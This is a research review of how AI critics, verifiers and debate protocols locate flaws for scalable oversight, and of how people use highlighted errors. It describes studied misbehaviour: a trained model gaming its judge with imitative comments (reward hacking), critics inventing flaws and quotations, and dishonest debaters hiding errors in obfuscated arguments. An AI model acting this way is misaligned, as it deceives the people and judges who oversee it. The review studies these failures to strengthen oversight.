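*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model based on GPT-4 that writes critiques of computer code. Each comment quotes the passage of code it refers to, so a critique gives both a location and a reason. In one example, a function is supposed to open files only from a safe directory. CriticGPT quotes the line that checks whether the file's path starts with the directory's name, and explains that an attacker could get past the check with a similarly named directory.

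To train CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also had to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the team didn't strictly enforce this. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, judging whether each one mentioned the inserted bug, left out anything serious, or contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. A reward model learned to predict their overall ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

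The inserted bugs made the ratings more reliable, because a rater who knows what is wrong can check whether a critique names it. On unaltered code, raters agreed less about which critique was better, and critics trained only on such code did much worse.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with natural bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. This test included only natural bugs that a person had already noticed.

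As with code reviewers that leave dozens of comments, a critic that reports more problems catches more real bugs and also invents more. McAleese and colleagues controlled this with a search over 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code, selecting the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but contain more false claims. The team didn't know which setting would be best for training other models. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could delete or edit them, did better than any setting of the model alone. Their critiques were about as complete as the model's and had fewer invented problems, though more than critiques people wrote without the model.

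The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. These reviewers found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, and the rating didn't change substantially in the rest. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% seems to cover only answers where CriticGPT had reported a problem.

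The tests used short pieces of code. The paper notes that a complex bug can extend over many lines and be hard to locate or explain, but it didn't investigate such bugs.

### Rewarding a verifier for more than the score

A critic can also learn to invent flaws because its reward depends only on the verdict. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this problem when they trained a verifier for mathematical proofs at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The verifier writes an analysis of a proof's problems and then gives a score: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. Experts had scored a sample of proofs, and the reward for the verifier's score was

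score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A second reward depended only on whether the response had the right format. The training did not check whether the problems described in the analysis were real, so a verifier could get full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and making up the reason.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added what they call meta-verification. Experts rated the verifier's analyses, considering whether the problems existed and whether they justified the score. The team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings, and then multiplied its rating into the verifier's reward:

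reward = format reward × score reward × quality of the analysis

For the theatre solution, which deserves a score of 0, the two rewards would work like this:

| Verifier's analysis | Verifier's score | Reward for the score alone | Reward with meta-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 has the wrong sign | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 3 is wrong because 9 × 120 isn't 1,080 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The solution has no problems | 1 | 0 | 0 |

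The second row assumes that the meta-verifier detects the false claim. Because the terms are multiplied, a verifier can't offset an invented flaw with an accurate score.

On proofs held back from training, the average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs were as accurate as before. However, the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, the model whose ratings the verifier had been trained to raise, so some of the increase may come from analyses that get higher ratings without being better. The average also presumably includes sound proofs, which have no flaw to name, so it doesn't measure how often the verifier names the real flaw in a flawed proof.

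Meta-verification also let the team label new proofs without experts. The verifier analyses each proof many times. If an analysis reports a problem, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and the analysis passes if most of those checks confirm the problem. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem is confirmed, the proof gets a 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

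This procedure uses the same advantage that critiques had in Saunders and colleagues' comparison, but here a model does the checking. Suppose one attempt at analysis finds a subtle error only 20% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 16 finds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%. The other attempts may report false problems, which the check has to remove. Shao and colleagues argue that this works because confirming a reported problem is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figure.

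The team then trained the proof-writing model to assess its own work. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. The new reward weights the proof's score at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24, and the self-assessment has to predict the verifier's score and describe real flaws. A failed proof scores 0.24 if the model describes its flaws accurately and zero if the model presents it as correct. When the final model didn't fully solve a competition problem, it typically identified the real flaws in its proof.

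*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) more strictly requires every critique to include evidence that a verifier can check within a fixed budget. Evidence that an answer is wrong might be a counterexample, a failing test or an internal contradiction. The critique counts only if the verifier upholds it. A critic may also object that the question is ambiguous, or that the answer leaves out too much to be checked.

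### Finding the planted error in a research paper

Research papers are much longer than these proofs, and a critic that objects to something in a paper may still miss the flaw that matters. FLAWS, the benchmark by Xi and colleagues, has 713 pairs, each containing a machine-learning paper and a planted error that undermines one of its claims. The judge receives the paper as a PDF and returns up to ten excerpts, with the most suspicious first. No excerpt may be longer than the longest passage in the answer key, so a judge can't succeed by highlighting whole pages.

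An excerpt counts as correct if its wording is similar enough to a passage in the key, or if a language model decides that the two correspond. On 253 cases where two human annotators agreed, this automatic scoring gave the same result as they did in 246. The table shows how often the planted error was among the judge's first excerpts:

| Judge | First excerpt | First three | First ten | Excerpts usually returned |
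|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4 or 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

Much of GPT-5's lead with ten excerpts comes from making more guesses. It returned about twice as many as Gemini, and with three excerpts the two were less than four points apart. A reviewer who checked only one passage per paper would find the planted error less than 10% of the time with any of these 2025 models.

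The low scores partly reflect the removal of easier errors, but a single failure to find an error doesn't mean a model can't find it. GPT-5 planted 265 of the errors and missed each of them once during filtering, but in the final test it found 30.9% of them, more than any other judge. The final scoring was more lenient than the filter's, and models' answers vary between attempts, which probably explains most of the change.

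FLAWS contains only flawed papers, so, like most agent-log benchmarks, it doesn't measure detection. It also gives credit for highlighting the right passage even if the judge misidentifies the flaw, for example by objecting to the notation instead of the actual error.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Several benchmarks from 2026 compare the judge's stated reason with the true flaw. *MMPCBench* (2026) gives models flawed questions with images and grades a model's explanation only when the model has noticed that something is wrong. The explanation gets 2 points for identifying the root cause, 1 if it is relevant but misses the root cause, and 0 if it is unrelated. Three AI judges do the grading, and they matched human annotators on 78% of 180 samples, so differences of a few points between models' scores may mean little.

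Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a similar condition in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. Their judges choose the better of two answers, one of which contains a planted flaw, and give a brief reason. When the choice is right, another model decides whether the reason identifies the relevant error or just restates the choice. On a set of difficult pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an adequate reason for 83.3% of its correct choices and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 44.4%. Li and colleagues say the two models are close in general ability, so a team that looked only at the choices could easily miss this difference. Some of the difference may come from luck, since a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time and then has no real reason to give.

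Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested newer models on a similar task. They took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and had a model make a small change that introduced a flaw, such as giving one method more tuning than its competitor. The judge saw each pair of designs twice, once in each order, and had to choose the sounder one. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly both times for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, where guessing would give 25%.

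Many models chose correctly in one order but not the other, most often when the original design came first, so some of their correct choices might have reflected a preference for the first option. To test this, Ebadian and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 compare the models' reasoning with the planted flaw in 8,781 such correct choices. The reasoning named the exact flaw in 85.5% of them, pointed to the right part of the design but gave a different reason in 14.4%, and found no flaw in 0.1%. The share that named the exact flaw ranged from 73.5% for MiniMax M2.5 to 92.6% for Opus 4.7, which was also the grader. On a sample of 160 cases, GPT-5.2 agreed with more than 90% of Opus 4.7's decisions.

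These rates are much higher than those in FLAWS, mainly because the judge can find the change by comparing the two designs, which differ in a median of 2% of the text. Nearly every explanation therefore pointed to the right part of the design, and the remaining task was to understand why the change mattered. When the judges scored each design separately, they ranked the original above its altered copy 4 to 19 percentage points less often. Opus 5 was still the best, at 68.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. About 14% of the pairs may have no clear flaw, according to a review by people with graduate training in machine learning.

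Judges also make the opposite mistake of naming the real flaw and still preferring the flawed design. In one case, a model noticed that a design leaked some information to the method under test, but preferred it because the design disclosed the leak. In other cases, models dismissed the flaw as standard practice, or criticized both designs without working out which problem was worse. One model's opinion of excluding failed runs depended on the order in which it saw the designs. It called the exclusion a red flag when it saw the original design first, but praised it for isolating the effect under study when it saw the flawed design first.

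## What the gap means for supervising stronger AI systems

Scalable oversight covers methods of supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check unaided. Most of these methods depend on the fact that a flaw in a long piece of work may be hard to find but easy to check once someone has pointed to it. If a judge gives only a verdict, without locating the flaw, its supervisor mostly has to trust it.

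The opposing view is that accurate verdicts are enough for most purposes. A developer who wants to discard bad outputs or reward a model for good ones needs to know which outputs are flawed, but not where the flaws are.

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 changes to a company's software, and 300 of them contain a bug. A judge flags 270 of the flawed changes (90%) and 70 of the sound ones (10%). If the company discards every flagged change, the share of flawed changes falls from 30% to 4.5% (30 of the remaining 660). Knowing where the bugs were would not have improved this result.

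Suppose an engineer wants to know which of the 340 rejections were justified. Reviewing a change from scratch takes an hour, so the job takes 340 hours if the judge gives only verdicts. Checking a named flaw takes five minutes. If the judge names the right place in 70% of the flawed changes it flags, the engineer can confirm 189 bugs after about 28 hours of checking. Of the other 151 changes, 81 have a bug somewhere other than the named place and 70 are sound. Telling these apart takes a full review of each, which adds 151 hours. The locations save almost half the work, and more accurate locations would save more.

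Locations don't help with the 30 flawed changes that the judge accepted, because it named no flaw in them. The filter also relies on a measurement of the judge's accuracy on changes with known bugs. The judge may be less accurate on harder work, or after the company has trained the AI system to satisfy the judge.

### Rejecting an answer for the right reason

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) argues that most studies of scalable oversight measure whether a method leads to correct verdicts, but few check whether judges reject flawed answers because of the real flaw. A method that gets verdicts right for other reasons may fail on harder problems.

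To make this check possible, they assembled five datasets of long answers with expert annotations of the errors. Four cover medicine, science, applied theorems and programming, and the fifth covers law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Models from 2024 and 2025 judged the answers and described any errors they found, and a Claude model decided whether each description matched the expert's. The table gives the best model's score for each task, followed by a comparison score in brackets:

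| Material | Verdicts (F1) | Flaws described correctly | Source of the comparison score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 0.94 (0.55) | 80% (34%) | One clinician |
| Science answers | 0.80 | 69% (79%) | o3, also shown a correct solution |
| Applied theorems | 0.87 | 87% (91%) | o3, also shown a correct solution |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 (0.89) | 77% (60%) | Human expert |
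| Arguments with the right conclusion for the wrong reason | not scored | 40% (26%) | Human expert |
| Surgery answers, by sentence | 0.94 (0.94) | 82% (85%) | Majority of three clinicians |

The two scores are on different scales, and a judge that called every science answer sound would already get an F1 of 0.67. The labels also limit the description scores. Even with a correct solution to compare against, o3 named the same first error as the experts in only 79% of the science answers.

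Comparing models avoids some of these problems. On the science answers, GPT-4o gave verdicts about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was worse at describing the flaws.

An argument can have the right conclusion but the wrong reason, as when someone correctly concludes that a program is faulty but blames a part that works. The best model explained what was wrong with such arguments in 40% of cases, and human experts did so in 26%. Some of these failures may be disagreements about how to describe the problem, since the experts often disagreed with each other. Still, the result suggests that supervisors will often miss a bad reason when the conclusion is right.

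### Debate

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large pull request that one system has written and the other reviews. The reviewer objects that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function's steps to defend it, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company's live system runs a different version. The human judge then only has to look up the version number.

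Like binary search, this procedure discards most of the remaining argument in each round. But the reviewer has to know which part to dispute, so it must locate the flaw as well as detect it.

Recent experiments mostly test a simpler form of debate, in which the judge reads a short exchange and gives a verdict. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Each person chose between two statements about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy with a single judge rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When one AI system argued for one answer, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

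People could have made about half of their gain from debate without learning anything, because judges who guessed after reading would have risen from 41.3% to 50%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though its drop could also be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined when a critic's objection helps a weaker judge. On programming problems and visual puzzles, they compared debate with a set-up in which only the answer's author argued. Adding a critic raised the judge's F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two.

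In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objection. A typical objection gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input that made the program fail. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what the critic had written. The share of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts that involved its own checking fell from 82% without a critic to 31% with one. An easily checked objection is of little use if the judge doesn't check it, but with only five pairings, the experiment can't separate the effect of a better critic from the effect of the judge's checking.

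Requiring an argument can also favour the wrong answer. In a longer version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues imagine a debate about which word is most likely to come next in a document. A model may be able to predict the right word from patterns it can't explain, but debate could train it to choose a word that is easier to defend.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found a more serious problem, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem, when they ran debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, even though neither could find the error.

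They show how it works with formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim, *F*. The debater picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Claim 1 is wrong if *A* is false, and claim 2 is wrong if *A* is true, because *F* is false. So exactly one of the claims is wrong, but the opponent can't tell which without knowing whether *A* is true. The debater can defend each claim the same way, using new statements, which gives four claims with one error. After ten rounds, exactly one of 1,024 claims is wrong.

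The opponent is certain that the argument contains an error, but can only say that each claim has about a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one. This is an extreme form of the detection-localization gap. The judge can't just side with the opponent, because a dishonest opponent could make the same objection to a long, sound argument. In either case, any claim the judge checks will almost certainly be correct.

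A second example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. To say which claim is wrong, the opponent would need to know something about the factors.

Barnes and Christiano concede that this argument looks suspicious, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard. They think the physics arguments were harder to distinguish from honest ones, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. They conclude that debate can verify only arguments that are short enough to search for errors or that would take many errors to overturn.

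### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with a protocol that relies on the second condition. One system, the prover, divides its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, so it never has to choose one to attack. The prover then picks a subclaim and states whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. A person judges the final subclaim. The prover gains from an error in the estimates only if it correctly states the direction of the error, and it gains more from larger errors.

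Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither system can identify it. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same at the next level, the estimate is off by at most 0.01. A prover that can't find the flaw in its own argument therefore gains almost nothing, and the estimator can win without identifying the flaw.

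For an honest prover to win, the protocol needs two main assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every subquestion that its argument raises, and the argument must be stable:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any one subclaim's answer is wrong, and ρ should be small. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority disappears only if a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, a single error removes the majority, so ρ is 50. In a proof where every step must hold, ρ equals the number of steps.

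The protocol may reject a correct answer if the prover has no stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, because people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgments all being right. This reasoning is more convincing for medical evidence than for mathematics, where sound arguments routinely depend on every step.

The guarantee against false arguments holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level. The theorem in the first version also had an error in its definition of stability, which a July 2026 version corrects.

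*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average guarantee with one that holds for every question. In its protocol, the opponent either wins the debate by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or picks a subclaim to examine. Suppose the prover falsely claims that two-thirds of 99 papers support a conclusion. It must then have misreported at least a quarter of the papers it counts as favourable, so examining one of them at random exposes an error with probability at least 1/4.

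With three levels of this kind, one run of the debate has at least a 1/64 chance of exposing an error, and about 190 runs raise that chance to 95%. Checking everything would mean examining 99³, or about 970,000, claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. Both protocols assume that people judge the final claims correctly.

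### Training on verdicts and on objections

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a judge's verdicts work as a reward. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge saw only the solution in one version, and also saw a critic's objection in the other. The model being trained also played the critic, and received a higher reward in that role when the judge rejected the solution.

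With verdicts alone, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the model largely kept its accuracy.

Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic (74.7%) than without one (72.6%), and it was 77.3% when a program checked the answers. But a developer who can't measure accuracy wouldn't know when to stop training, so avoiding the later decline matters more than reaching a higher peak.

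This is evidence that verdicts become less reliable when a model trains against them, but it doesn't show that the critic named real flaws. The critic's reward depended on persuading the judge, and it learned to quibble over the wording of problems as well as to point out skipped steps. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length.

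In a separate test, the model learned to classify solutions accurately when it was rewarded based on the true answers, but made only slow progress when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Being able to detect errors didn't make it good at persuading a judge that they were there.

Rewarding a critic for finding real flaws requires checking that the flaws it reports are real, as DeepSeek's meta-verification does. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how a developer will use the judge. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. In their three successful pairings, a critic cut the share of wrong answers accepted by 7 to 10 points without clearly increasing the share of right answers rejected. For a single round of filtering,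 checking the reported flaws is harder to justify, because a reward model that is worse at locating errors can be about as good at choosing between finished solutions.

### How people use highlighted errors

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether highlighting likely errors helps professional translators. In the main experiment, 24 translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights, while others saw words highlighted by xCOMET, by a method based on the translation model's uncertainty, or according to several other translators' edits.

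None of the highlights made translators consistently faster, but translators who saw them corrected 16% to 20% more of the serious errors the researchers had planted. Even so, most thought the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would have missed, and several found the highlights distracting.

Highlights also changed how much translators edited the rest of the text. The table compares translators who saw highlights with those who worked on the same text without them. The figures for the rest of the text are calculated from the published ratios.

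| Language and source of highlights | Highlighted text edited (with, without highlights) | Other text edited (with, without highlights) |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, human edits | 37%, 18% | 8%, 3% |
| Italian, xCOMET | 28%, 14% | 14%, 4% |
| Dutch, human edits | 26%, 28% | 6%, 11% |
| Dutch, xCOMET | 24%, 28% | 7%, 12% |

When the Italian translators saw highlights, they edited more of both the highlighted text and the rest. The Dutch translators edited the highlighted text about as often as they would have without highlights, but changed over 40% less of the rest. They may have assumed that text without highlights was correct. But each group had only three translators, so personal habits could explain both patterns.

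*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for highlighting claims that a model is unsure about, warns about the same assumption. The method gives its lowest uncertainty scores to false claims that a model repeats every time, so it would leave some of the worst errors unhighlighted.

Code reviewers also tend to focus on the lines that an AI review flags. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed programs with planted problems, either alone or starting from an AI review. Those who started from a GPT-4 review reported more problems on average (11.8 compared with 7.7) but were no more likely to find the planted ones. They kept about 7 of the roughly 9 problems GPT-4 raised, and mostly commented on the lines it flagged. Across all reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers working alone.

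In a third condition, the developers received a review that named every planted problem, and they usually kept all of its comments. So people seem willing to accept correct locations, but an incomplete review can draw their attention away from other parts of the code. None of these studies deliberately highlighted the wrong places, so they don't measure how much harm misplaced highlights do.

The information shown with an error's location may also affect how well people check it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against PDF documents. Passages retrieved from the document and explanations written by a language model both saved time, but the explanations made people rely more on the answers and notice fewer of the wrong ones. A retrieved passage shows the reader where to look without adding an argument for a conclusion. For more complex checks, the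 study suggests that people may be more accurate with the whole document.
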